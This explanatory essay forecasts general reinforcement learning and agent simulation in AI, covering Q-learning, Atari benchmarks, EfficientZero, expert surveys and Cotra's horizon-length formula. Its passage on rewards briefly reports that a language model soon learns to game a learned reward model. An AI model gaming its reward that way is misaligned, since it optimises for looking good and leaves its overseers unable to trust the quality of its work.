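# Forecasting General Reinforcement Learning and Agent Simulation in AI Systems

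## What are the two abilities, and why forecast them separately?

Reinforcement learning and text prediction are the two training methods behind most AI systems that pursue goals competently. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a score called reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In text prediction, a system learns to guess the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Much of that writing records people trying to get something done, so a system that guesses well can end up producing the next step of somebody's plan. DeepMind's game-playing programs of the 2010s were trained mainly with RL, and OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was trained with text prediction. Developers have since combined the methods, and the leading systems of 2026 are language models trained with RL after they had learned to predict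 text.

Forecasters can ask how long it will take RL to produce a system that can learn almost any task from reward and, separately, how long it will take text prediction to produce a model that can act as a capable person would. The answers bear on the date of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

### Learning from reward

In RL, a *state* is the situation the system is in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward over an episode, usually counting later rewards a little less than early ones. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the aim is to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

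For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with two squares, A and B, and an exit beyond B. It starts in A and can move left or right, but moving left from A only bumps it into a wall. The robot gets 10 points for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, and no points for anything else.

Q-learning, a standard RL method, keeps a number for every action in every state: an estimate of the reward still to come if the robot takes that action. All the numbers start at zero. After each move the program updates one of them:

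new value = old value + ½ × (reward + 0.9 × best value in the next square − old value)

The ½ sets how fast the robot learns, and the 0.9 is γ. At first every number is 0, so the robot moves at random. Suppose it goes right twice. The move out of A earns nothing and leads to a square with no value yet, so its number stays at 0. The move out of B earns 10 points, so its number rises from 0 to 5, halfway to 10. If the robot goes right again in the next episode, the move out of A now leads to a square worth 5, and its number rises to ½ × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25.

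| After episode | Value of "right" in A | Value of "right" in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

The values for "left" settle at 8.1 in both squares, provided the robot keeps trying that move occasionally. A policy of taking the highest-valued action therefore goes right every time. If someone carries the robot back from B to A, it heads for the exit again. This is a simple form of goal-directed behaviour, and the robot learned it entirely from the score, without anyone telling it where the exit was.

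The corridor also shows why learning can take many moves. The robot has nothing to learn from until it finds the exit for the first time. If it moves at random, that takes six moves on average, or 10,100 if there are a hundred squares before the exit.

### Learning from text

Pre-training is the text-prediction stage. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program then adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The result of this training is a base model. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

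This process can produce goal-directed behaviour even though no step in it checks whether a task was completed. Suppose the training text contains thousands of logs from robots that walked the corridor, each reading "in A, moved right; in B, moved right; exit". A model that has learned these logs will continue "in A, moved" with "right". If a small program carries out each of the model's predicted moves on a real robot, the robot will reach the exit without ever having received a reward.

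Richer text gives a language model more complex goals to infer. It is hard to continue an engineer's record of tracing a fault well without some grasp of what the engineer was looking for, or to continue a chess master's moves well without some grasp of the master's plan. For this reason, some researchers describe language models as simulators, though they disagree about how agentic the simulated characters are.

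If the logs instead come from clumsy robots that wandered before they found the way out, the best predictor of those logs will wander too. Similarly, pre-training penalises a model for predicting the winning chess move when the recorded player blundered. RL does not penalise departures from human behaviour, but it also provides no human examples to learn from.

### What would count as arrival?

The corridor robot has learned only one task. If we wall up its exit and open another at the left-hand end, it will keep bumping into the new wall until enough failures have lowered its learned values. A program with similarly narrow competence can beat every human at Go but be unable to start on a set of accounts.

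General RL competence is the ability to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks from reward with about as much experience as a person needs. The limit on experience matters. A program that mastered a thousand different games, after several human lifetimes of practice at each, would have breadth but would be little use for a job in which every attempt takes a week. It would lack sample efficiency, which is a measure of how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

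A forecaster could use a secret set of tasks to test whether a system has general RL competence. Someone outside the developer would write a hundred tasks. The system would get observations, a set of actions and a reward, and would have the same number of hours as people who are new to the tasks. It would pass if it matched the median newcomer on, say, eighty of them. That threshold is arbitrary, and any other would work if everyone agreed on it beforehand.

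The choice of what the system may know at the start is more serious. A person starts a new task with decades of experience, and a language model starts with what it learned from a vast amount of text. A model that learned quickly because of that text would pass the test, and for most practical purposes that would be good enough. But its success would be very weak evidence of how far learning from reward alone had come, so a forecast of that ability has to exclude systems that learned from human text.

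Agent simulation happens when a language model behaves like a goal-directed agent because it is predicting what such an agent would do next. Even early language models could do this in a weak form, such as carrying on a dialogue in the voice of a detective. The form worth forecasting is capable and general, so that a simulated accountant can balance the books, a simulated engineer can find the fault, and the same holds for most kinds of work that people can describe in writing. The starting point matters here too. The test needs a base model, because any later model's success might be due as much to RL as to prediction.

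It also needs to score results, because a transcript that convinces a reader shows only that the behaviour is plausible. For example, a simulated surgeon's notes can have a flawless tone and still describe an operation that would kill the patient.

*Digital humans in a virtual world*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, turns this worry into an argument against the whole approach. It argues that language models connect words only with other words, and that human readers connect them with the world. It concludes that scaling alone offers only a remote prospect of autonomous general intelligence, partly because "LLMs don't do anything". It describes an alternative that starts with simple agents whose control systems let them behave adaptively in an environment.

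The essay's complaint that language models don't do anything is out of date, since they now run commands, edit files and carry out long software jobs. But the models that do this well have been trained with RL, so their success is little evidence for or against the essay's narrower claim about scaling up prediction alone.

### Three routes, and which comes first

It may be that neither ability has to arrive in full. One early version of that idea turns up in an unlikely place, an argument about copyright on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* opens with a proposal to slow AI down by making developers license the material they train on. A commenter worried about the side effects. Predictors in the style of GPT-3 seemed fairly benign to this commenter, and they depend on other people's text. Full RL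 agents seemed more dangerous and need far less copyrighted data, so a licensing rule might push companies towards them. (An RL agent makes its own data by acting. It may get through a vast amount of experience, but it owes nobody a licence for it.)

Another reply in the thread brought in a hybrid. Its writer's best guess for an early form of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was a massive language model "hooked up to some RL system". That makes three routes:

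- **Full RL agents** learn nearly everything from reward. One commenter calls this "muzero-style AGI", after DeepMind's MuZero, which learned board games and video games without being given the rules.
- **Pure simulation** relies on prediction alone. The model has to be good enough to produce a very capable agent, and people have to be able to call that agent up when they want it.
- **The combination** starts from a language model and improves its behaviour with RL.

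In a later comment, the commenter forecasts that the combination may need only intermediate levels of both abilities, whereas AGI-level RL and AGI-level simulation "would take longer". The commenter adds that people are still working on RL.

The comment probably dates from late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reply in the thread links to the website of an investigation into GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant. The person replying says they had heard of the investigation the day before from a post called *Is GitHub Copilot in legal trouble?*. Matthew Butterick (2022) announced the investigation on 17 October 2022, and nobody in the thread mentions the lawsuit he filed on 3 November. The comment was therefore a real forecast, made well before the combination became the standard recipe for a leading model.

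It doesn't give a mechanism, but a simple calculation shows one. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time and a reward only at the end. A system that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes, so RL has very few rewards to learn from. A language model that has read about similar tasks might choose correctly 90% of the time at each step. It would then succeed in about 35% of episodes, and RL could immediately start making those successes more common. A model that predicts better therefore has less to discover during RL.

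Reinforcement learning also reduces how well simulation has to work. Under pure simulation, a prompt alone must get the model to behave like an expert reliably. When the two are combined, the model only needs to behave like an expert some of the time, because training can reinforce the good attempts.

The combination needs less of both abilities, but it may still not arrive earlier, because it has to wait for the slower of the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that general RL competence is 20 years away and capable simulation is 10, while the combination needs a level of RL that is 5 years away and a level of simulation that is 2. The combination then arrives in 5 years, before either full ability. But if RL research stalls, so that even the intermediate level takes 12 years, pure simulation arrives first. The combination comes first only if both intermediate levels are reached before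 either full ability. The commenter's remark about ongoing RL work matters because the conclusion does not follow without some steady progress in RL.

Another ingredient, which the licensing thread leaves out, is a reward worth learning from. In August 2024, almost two years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy judged that nobody had yet convincingly achieved real RL on a language model "in an open domain, at scale". The reward in common use came from a second model that predicts which answers human raters will like. Karpathy called it "just a vibe check" and warned that a language model soon learns to game it. A game of Go has a winner, but it is much harder to say what would count as winning when summarizing an article. Developers soon got around part of the problem by using tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but there is still no objective score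 for an article summary.

The date of transformative AI can therefore depend as much on the route as on the speed of research. A forecaster who estimates when each ability will be complete, and takes the earlier date, will predict too late a date if a combination of partial versions of both is enough to produce transformative AI. If good rewards are too scarce outside mathematics and code, that combination could stall, and the two longer forecasts would become relevant again.

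## How far has learning from reward alone come, and did forecasters foresee it?

Video games are the closest the field has had to a test of general RL competence. They keep score automatically, a program can play them millions of times, and they differ enough that only a fairly broad method can do well on all of them. Forecasters have predicted dates for game milestones since 2016, and several of those dates have passed.

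### The forecasts and what happened

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, the researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, with a few dozen people answering each question. Grace's team turned each person's answers into a curve showing the probability of reaching the milestone by each year, then averaged the curves and reported the year the average reached 50%.

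The table sets their game forecasts beside two questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events.

| Milestone | Date given a 50% chance | Closest result from RL | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | About 2025 (2016 survey) | Agent57, March 2020 | Met five years early |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | About 2023 (2016 survey) | EfficientZero, 2021, with two hours' practice | Not clearly met |
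| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 (2016 survey) | AlphaStar, 2019 | Narrowly missed by AlphaStar |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within ten minutes | Late 2028 (2016 survey) | None close | Forecast date still ahead |
| "Weakly general AI", including Montezuma's Revenge | June 2028 (Metaculus, June 2026) | Separate programs for separate parts | Open in June 2026 |
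| Learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes | April 2026 (Metaculus, November 2025) | None close | Open in November 2025 |

The clearest surprise was on Atari games, where DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games about five years before the date the survey had forecast. But the size of the error depends on how one combines the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey, built a single curve from the median respondent's parameters instead of averaging everyone's curves. This method gave a forecast of late 2033 for the same 2016 respondents, which would be more than thirteen years too late.

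The "human-level" benchmark was also lower than the term suggests. AI Impacts' *Atari early* notes that the human scores came largely from professional game testers who had two hours to practise each game. Players online have posted higher scores for some of the games.

The survey respondents expected a program to beat novices at half the games after 20 minutes of practice, and one to beat testers at all the games with unlimited practice about two years later. The order turned out to be the reverse. Unlimited practice was the easier condition because developers could run the games for longer. EfficientZero may have overtaken novices at some games within 20 minutes of practice, but the survey never defined how well a novice plays.

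AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, ranked in the top 0.15% of players, which *Forecasting AI Progress* did not count as beating the very best. It is also poor evidence about learning from reward alone, because StarCraft II has so many possible actions that DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate a large collection of human games. The program then played against versions of itself for 60,000 years of game time, by one estimate. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

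For the unfamiliar computer game, the best progress has come from outside pure RL. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one test set-up, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels in a set of new games.

The experts surveyed in 2016 got the timing of milestones about right on average, but their forecasts for individual milestones were only a little better than answering 50% to everything. Their probabilities implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* counted two, Atari and poker. With so few milestones, that difference could easily be chance. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* later gave the respondents a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the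 outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Making every forecast timeline 1.5 times longer would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making every timeline that much shorter would have worsened it to 0.29.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reran the survey in 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). A commenter on the Brier analysis complained that the 2022 respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including at least one that AI had clearly already reached.

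The 2023 survey has a similar weakness. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks, including all those from earlier surveys, whether or not AI had already achieved them. No game was among the tasks that respondents put more than ten years away. But a 2023 forecast about Atari may be better evidence of whether the respondent had heard of Agent57 than of the future of RL.

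### Why Montezuma's Revenge keeps coming up

In most Atari games, a program that presses buttons at random soon scores something. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any points. This is like the long corridor in the previous section, but with more ways to die. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) described the first deep RL program to finish the game's first level. Human demonstrations guided the program towards the rewards. Forecasters had the timing roughly right. Anthony (2017) posted a related question on Metaculus, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?*, and the last estimate before it closed was June 2019.

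The speed of learning has been harder to forecast. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when a program will learn the game in under 30 minutes. In December 2024 the median forecast was July 2025. During 2025 it moved to January 2026 and then to April 2026, a slip of nine months within about a year.

The game is also one part of a better-known question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, a single system must:

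- pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls.

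The median date on Metaculus was 2026 in February 2025, April 2027 in September 2025, and June 2028 by June 2026. Language models improved greatly over the same period, so the later dates don't mean that AI slowed down by two years. Nobody earns much by getting one system to meet this particular list of requirements, and the median can slip simply because no developer tries. The forecasts therefore reflect the question's rules more than they reflect expectations about general ability.

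### How EfficientZero learned in two hours

DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, played each game for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues presented a program that got similar results with one five-hundredth of the experience. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play.

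To compare games, researchers use a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester, also with about two hours' practice, scores 100%:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

EfficientZero's median score across the games was 116%. The previous best program, SPR, had reached 41.5%.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. One part of MuZero's neural network turns the screen into a list of numbers, the *abstract state*. Another predicts the next abstract state after a given action. Others predict the immediate reward, the total future reward and which actions look promising.

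Before each move, MuZero explores possible futures inside this model. It has no time to try every sequence, so it scores each action roughly as follows and explores the highest:

estimated value + prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

The prior is the network's initial guess at how promising the action is. The full formula also multiplies the second term by a slowly changing factor. Suppose "left" and "right" look equally good, but the search has tried left nine times and never tried right. The fraction is √9 ÷ 10 = 0.3 for left and √9 ÷ 1 = 3 for right, so the search tries right next. When the search ends, the actions with the most visits are usually better choices than the network's first guesses, so MuZero trains the network to match the visit counts. This gives the next search a better starting point.

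With only two hours of play, however, MuZero managed a median of just 23%. Ye and colleagues made three changes.

EfficientZero's most important addition to MuZero was a *self-supervised consistency loss*. MuZero's model learned mainly from rewards and estimates of future rewards, which are single numbers and often zero. EfficientZero also predicts the next abstract state and is penalised for any difference between that prediction and the abstract state computed from the real next screen. Every frame therefore supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from, even if the player scores nothing.

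The second change was to predict the sum of the rewards over the next few steps, called the *value prefix*, instead of each reward separately. EfficientZero does this because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. For example, if a Pong player stands still as the ball flies past, it is easy to predict that they will lose a point soon, but not in which frame.

The remaining change was a better way to reanalyse old data. A program with little experience has to reuse games it recorded when it played worse. Suppose in an old game of Pong it lost a point on the third step through a mistake it would no longer make. With γ = 0.9, that loss contributes 0.9² × (−1) = −0.81 to the recorded value of the starting position. EfficientZero can keep only the first step's reward, 0, and run a new search from the next position with its current policy. If the search values that position at 0.5,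 the corrected value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The older the recording, the fewer steps of recorded rewards EfficientZero uses before switching to a new search.

Ye and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time. Without the consistency loss, the median fell from 116% to 34%. It fell to 55% without the value prefix and to 84% without the correction to old data.

Scores varied widely around the median. In Breakout, the human tester scored 30.5 and EfficientZero scored 406.5, which is about 1,400% on the normalised scale. In Seaquest, the human scored about 42,000 and EfficientZero about 1,000, or 2%. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. It used a separately trained network for each game, so nothing learned in Breakout carried over to Pong.

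*EfficientZero*, an explanatory essay on LessWrong, notes that the comparison is unfair to the program in one way, because the program started with random numbers and had none of the human testers' earlier experience. It also notes that the benchmark leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge, where the main difficulty is finding the first reward.

### Did it shorten the road to transformative AI?

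One argument for long timelines had been that AI was decades away from learning from as little data as people do. EfficientZero appeared to achieve this with a few modest changes to an existing program, and some readers concluded that researchers had not been trying very hard.

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about how surprising EfficientZero was. Christiano expected progress on valuable problems to be fairly smooth, because many people work on them and pick up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero might flatly contradict that view, because he saw it as a sudden jump in the part of the field he considered most AGI-like, on a problem DeepMind had worked on.

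They first had to decide how big the jump was. A median 2.8 times higher is a poor measure of how much easier learning has become, so Yudkowsky wanted to know how much more data the older program would need to match the new one's score. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as much. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher, but thought a fourfold gain was unremarkable because the benchmark had perhaps improved fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years. He also pointed out that few people had worked on the benchmark, and that simply combining MuZero's search with SPR's better predictions would have beaten the record.

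Yudkowsky replied that the same explanation could apply to the end of the world, since the method that leads to AGI might also be one that few people had tried hard to improve for a couple of years. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, whereas learning Atari quickly had "tiny economic relevance". Richard Ngo, another participant, asked why DeepMind would neglect sample efficiency if it believed this was on the path to AGI. Christiano answered that learning an Atari game in two hours was mostly about learning to see, and had little to do with how people pick up a game so fast.

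Events since then support Christiano's view of where progress would come from. Today's leading systems grew out of language modelling, which became one of the most crowded and expensive research fields in history, while Atari 100k remained a specialist benchmark. But Yudkowsky's claim was about the last step before AGI, which could still come from a neglected idea.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, had a different objection. He decided that data efficiency was not quite what he cared about. EfficientZero plans one time step at a time, which he regarded as a kind of brute force. He thought it had moved the brute force into simulation, where the benchmark doesn't count it. A person, by contrast, can decide to go to the shop for cucumbers without considering the millions of muscle movements involved, then fill in the details at whatever level is useful.

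Another commenter replied with a calculation that started from EfficientZero's two hours of Atari experience, or roughly 1,000 seven-second clips. If a dangerous or transformative task also needed 1,000 examples, but each took 20,000 hours, it would require 20 million hours of experience, ten million times as much as EfficientZero had. If hardware became a hundred times cheaper by 2030, and someone spent $10 billion on it instead of $10,000 and ran it for 100 days instead of one, they would have ten billion times the computing power. That would be enough for the longer examples and a network a thousand times larger.

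The calculation shows that computing power need not be the obstacle, but it assumes that the program can get the experience it needs. An attempt lasting 20,000 hours takes more than two years, so it fits into a 100-day run only if a simulator runs eight times faster than real time. Such a simulator is hard to build for most jobs worth automating. Byrnes raised a related problem with learning from finished work. Good research essays show what the writers concluded but not how they worked it out, so a program trained on them might memorise the insights without learning to have new ones.

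### Broader methods, but still a great deal of practice

Pure RL has become much more general since 2021. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model of its environment. It trains its policy on outcomes predicted by that model, rather than searching before every move. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, which was a real advance because engineers usually have to retune an RL method for each new problem. DreamerV3 was also the first program to obtain a diamond in Minecraft without learning from human play, a task that requires gathering materials and making a series of tools. But it still learns every task from scratch, and general RL competence requires quick learning as well as breadth.

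Dreamer 4, also from 2025, obtained diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a model of the game from recordings of people playing and then practised inside that model. This could matter greatly for robots, which can break things while they learn. The result is weaker evidence about learning from reward alone, because the recordings showed the program how people play.

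The corridor robot in the previous section learned with a rule that people had written. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a program discover such a rule instead. Many agents learned in many environments using a candidate rule, and an outer training process adjusted the rule so that the agents would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on Atari and also worked well in environments that weren't used to discover it. If more RL research can be automated this way, forecasts based on the past pace of human ideas will underestimate the pace of progress.

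There is also evidence that the usual benchmarks flatter RL. Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, in *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (2025), built 43 environments that require deep lookahead. Imagine trying each possible move, finishing the game at random many times and choosing the move with the best average score. If this works, the environment has a short *effective horizon*, and many popular benchmarks do. If a good move looks no better than a bad one until the player has found several more good moves, the effective horizon is long. (This is a different quantity from the "effective horizon length" in compute-based forecasts.)

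The new environments are otherwise easy. They have few states, short episodes, no randomness and rewards that give hints along the way. Even so, PPO, a widely used method that makes successful actions more likely in small steps, found the best policy in only 8 of the 43, and DQN found it in 12. The results show that a program can play dozens of Atari games well and still fail at small puzzles in which the right first move has no visible benefit. They don't show how EfficientZero or Dreamer would do, because neither PPO nor DQN plans with a learned model.

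With enough training, simple methods can still do surprisingly well. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) used PPO to train a small network from scratch on Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, crafting and magic. The network earned 71% of the maximum reward and reached the sixth level. Training took 20 billion steps, or about 630 years at one action per second. A week later, *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed NetHack, one of the games that inspired Craftax, on its third attempt and with access to the source code.

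## How much more training do longer tasks need?

An Atari player often finds out within seconds whether a move was a mistake, while someone who runs a company may have to wait years. If an AI system needs as many lessons to learn to run a company as to play Atari, and each lesson takes millions of times longer, the total training required becomes enormous. This reasoning was the largest source of uncertainty in an influential 2020 forecast of transformative AI, and it could move the forecast date by decades. Later experiments suggest that longer tasks need more training, but that the increase can be much smaller than their length implies.

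### Why delayed reward makes learning harder

Longer tasks need more training mainly because it is harder to work out which action earned the reward. Suppose a program makes 100 decisions in an episode, each with an even chance of earning a point, and receives only the total at the end. It can test a choice by comparing episodes with and without it. The right choice is worth one point, but luck in the other 99 decisions typically moves the total by about five, so the program needs about 400 episodes to identify the right choice with reasonable confidence. With 10,000 decisions in an episode, luck moves the total by about 50 points, and the program needs about 40,000 episodes.

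The same noise affects RL methods that train neural networks. After each batch of experience, these methods estimate a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that training changes) to earn more reward. Longer delays make this estimate noisier, and researchers usually compensate by averaging over more experience.

Long episodes also leave time for fewer trials. In a year, a program could play an hour-long game 8,760 times but finish a year-long project only once, unless it runs many copies or has a fast simulator. The first reward may also be very hard to find, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

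### The biological anchors formula

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The estimates that carried the most weight came from this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in a second. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.
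- **P** is the number of parameters, and **K × P^α** is the number of lessons that a model of that size needs. Cotra took K to be about 1,700 and α to be about 0.8.
- **H** is the *effective horizon length*: how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

When a model predicts text, it gets feedback on every word, so the horizon, H, is about a second. If only the result of a year-long project can show whether the model has improved, H is a year. The computation needed is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much computation.

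Cotra used the formula to estimate the cost of training a small model to learn any new video game as quickly as a person does. A person takes about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. With 3 billion parameters, the model would need about 65 billion lessons. At 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at a compute price that Cotra considered optimistic for 2020. If a minute of play were enough to tell a better learner from a worse one, the cost would be about $3 million.

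A model with the computing power of a human brain would need far more. Cotra thought that any horizon from a second to several years was plausible, and divided the range into three classes:

| Class | Effective horizon length | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
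| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The figures in the last column are rough. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that studies AI trends, puts the short and long medians at about 10³² and 10³⁷. Cotra gave the three classes 15%, 30% and 20% of the probability, and divided the rest between other biological comparisons and the possibility that all the estimates were too low.

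Cotra took a horizon of a year seriously, even though much work gives quicker feedback, mainly because a transformative model would probably have to learn new jobs about as efficiently as people do. Standard training algorithms are much less efficient, so developers might have to train a model to be a good learner, treating the process of learning a whole skill as one training example. Natural selection seems to have produced this ability in animals over generations that lasted months or years, and Cotra used that generation length as a starting guess for the horizon.

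The effect on the forecast date depends on how fast developers can afford more computation. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that spending on training would double every two years after 2025. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would double affordable effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) about 1.3 times a year.

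A horizon a million times longer takes 20 more doublings, or about 15 years. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Once spending reaches that cap, only prices and algorithms improve, so 20 doublings take about 25 years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to 32 years causes a delay of between 23 and 37 years.

### Is the need proportional to the horizon?

If 10¹³ seconds of experience are enough at a one-second horizon, and the experience required is proportional to the horizon, a task with a million-second horizon requires 10¹⁹ seconds. But part of what a system has to learn, such as recognising objects or writing grammatical sentences, is no harder when the final reward is far away. The requirement might instead be 10¹³ + 10⁹ × H seconds, where H is the horizon in seconds. A million-second horizon would then require only about 10¹⁵ seconds, ten thousand times less.

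| Horizon | Seconds needed if proportional | Seconds needed if 10¹³ + 10⁹ × H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1 billion seconds (32 years) | 10²² | 10¹⁸ |

With these invented figures, the fixed part is the larger one for horizons up to about three hours. Beyond that, the training needed becomes almost proportional to the horizon, but it starts from a much lower level.

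Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found this pattern in a toy task. A program saw a handwritten digit and got a point for naming it correctly. The next digit was chosen at random, so only the immediate reward depended on the answer. The researchers then artificially lengthened the horizon, from 1 step up to 256, by making the algorithm also credit each answer with later rewards. As in the example of the 100 decisions, these extra rewards were pure noise.

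Theory predicted how much this would hurt. If h is the horizon in steps, the variance of the gradient, a measure of its noise, is approximately

A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

where A is the noise in the task itself and B reflects the credit that goes to the wrong actions. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, and at h = 100 it is about 98. A program can make up for twice the variance by using twice as much data, so the experience it needs should have a fixed part and a part roughly proportional to the horizon. The amount that the networks needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

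Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on three games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically, and on a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2. Scores in such games don't rise smoothly with training. In the shooting game StarPilot, for instance, getting from 0 to 10 points takes real skill at aiming and dodging, while getting from 10 to 20 takes little more. They therefore measured a program's *intrinsic performance*, the least computation with which a network of any size could reach the same score. For a network with N parameters and E steps of experience, intrinsic performance I roughly followed

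I^(−β) = (a/N)^x + (b/E)^y

where the other letters are constants that differ between games. Performance is poor if either the network is too small or the experience too short.

The best network size therefore grows as a power of the computing budget. The exponent was between about 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes earlier measurements for language models. But the multiplier varied enormously. To use computation efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit-naming task with a horizon of 1. This supports Cotra's decision to include a large, uncertain multiplier. Delay may not account for the whole difference, though, because Dota 2 also differs from naming digits in almost every other way.

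The digit task rewards every correct answer, so the program never has to search for its first reward. That search is often the hardest part of a long task. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and added that there may be no realistic tasks for which the fixed part is negligible.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) objects more generally that earlier studies, including the one discussed here, fitted curves to their results without checking how well the curves predicted new results. It also argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments. This casts doubt on a forecast that extrapolates over many powers of ten.

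### Learning long tasks from short ones

The digit experiment varied the horizon but kept the training method the same. Developers can change the method, and Cotra listed several ways they might shorten the horizon. For example, an experienced person can reward a good decision before its consequences arrive, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together.

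Some long-range behaviour may also be simple. Cotra imagined an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward by moving left for 10,000 steps. The agent needs a lot of practice to learn how to move, but very little to learn to keep going left. OpenAI's Dota 2 program was a real example. It played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20, largely because it was so good at fast combat.

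The average horizon therefore depends on how many of the lessons have to be long. One of Cotra's models has ten horizon lengths, each ten times longer than the one before, from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the lessons has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the rest has the next shortest, and so on, and all the remaining lessons have the longest. If q is 0.2, about 13% of lessons have the longest horizon, and the average is 4.4 years. If q is 0.8, only about one lesson in two million has the longest horizon, and the average is 15 minutes. Cotra did not know which value of q was closer to the truth.

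Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that nobody could measure the horizon well enough to use it for this kind of forecast. The feedback loops in running a company seem to be up to 100 million times longer than those in balancing a pole. But people learning to run a company probably get much of their feedback far sooner, and nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter lessons or how much weight to give each one.

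A commenter suggested that α was the bigger problem, since plausible values from 0.3 to 1.6 would give anywhere from about 10⁷ to 10²⁴ lessons. The post's author replied that α was probably close to 1, but that the horizon would still be hard to estimate. The author leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had often turned long tasks into short learning problems.

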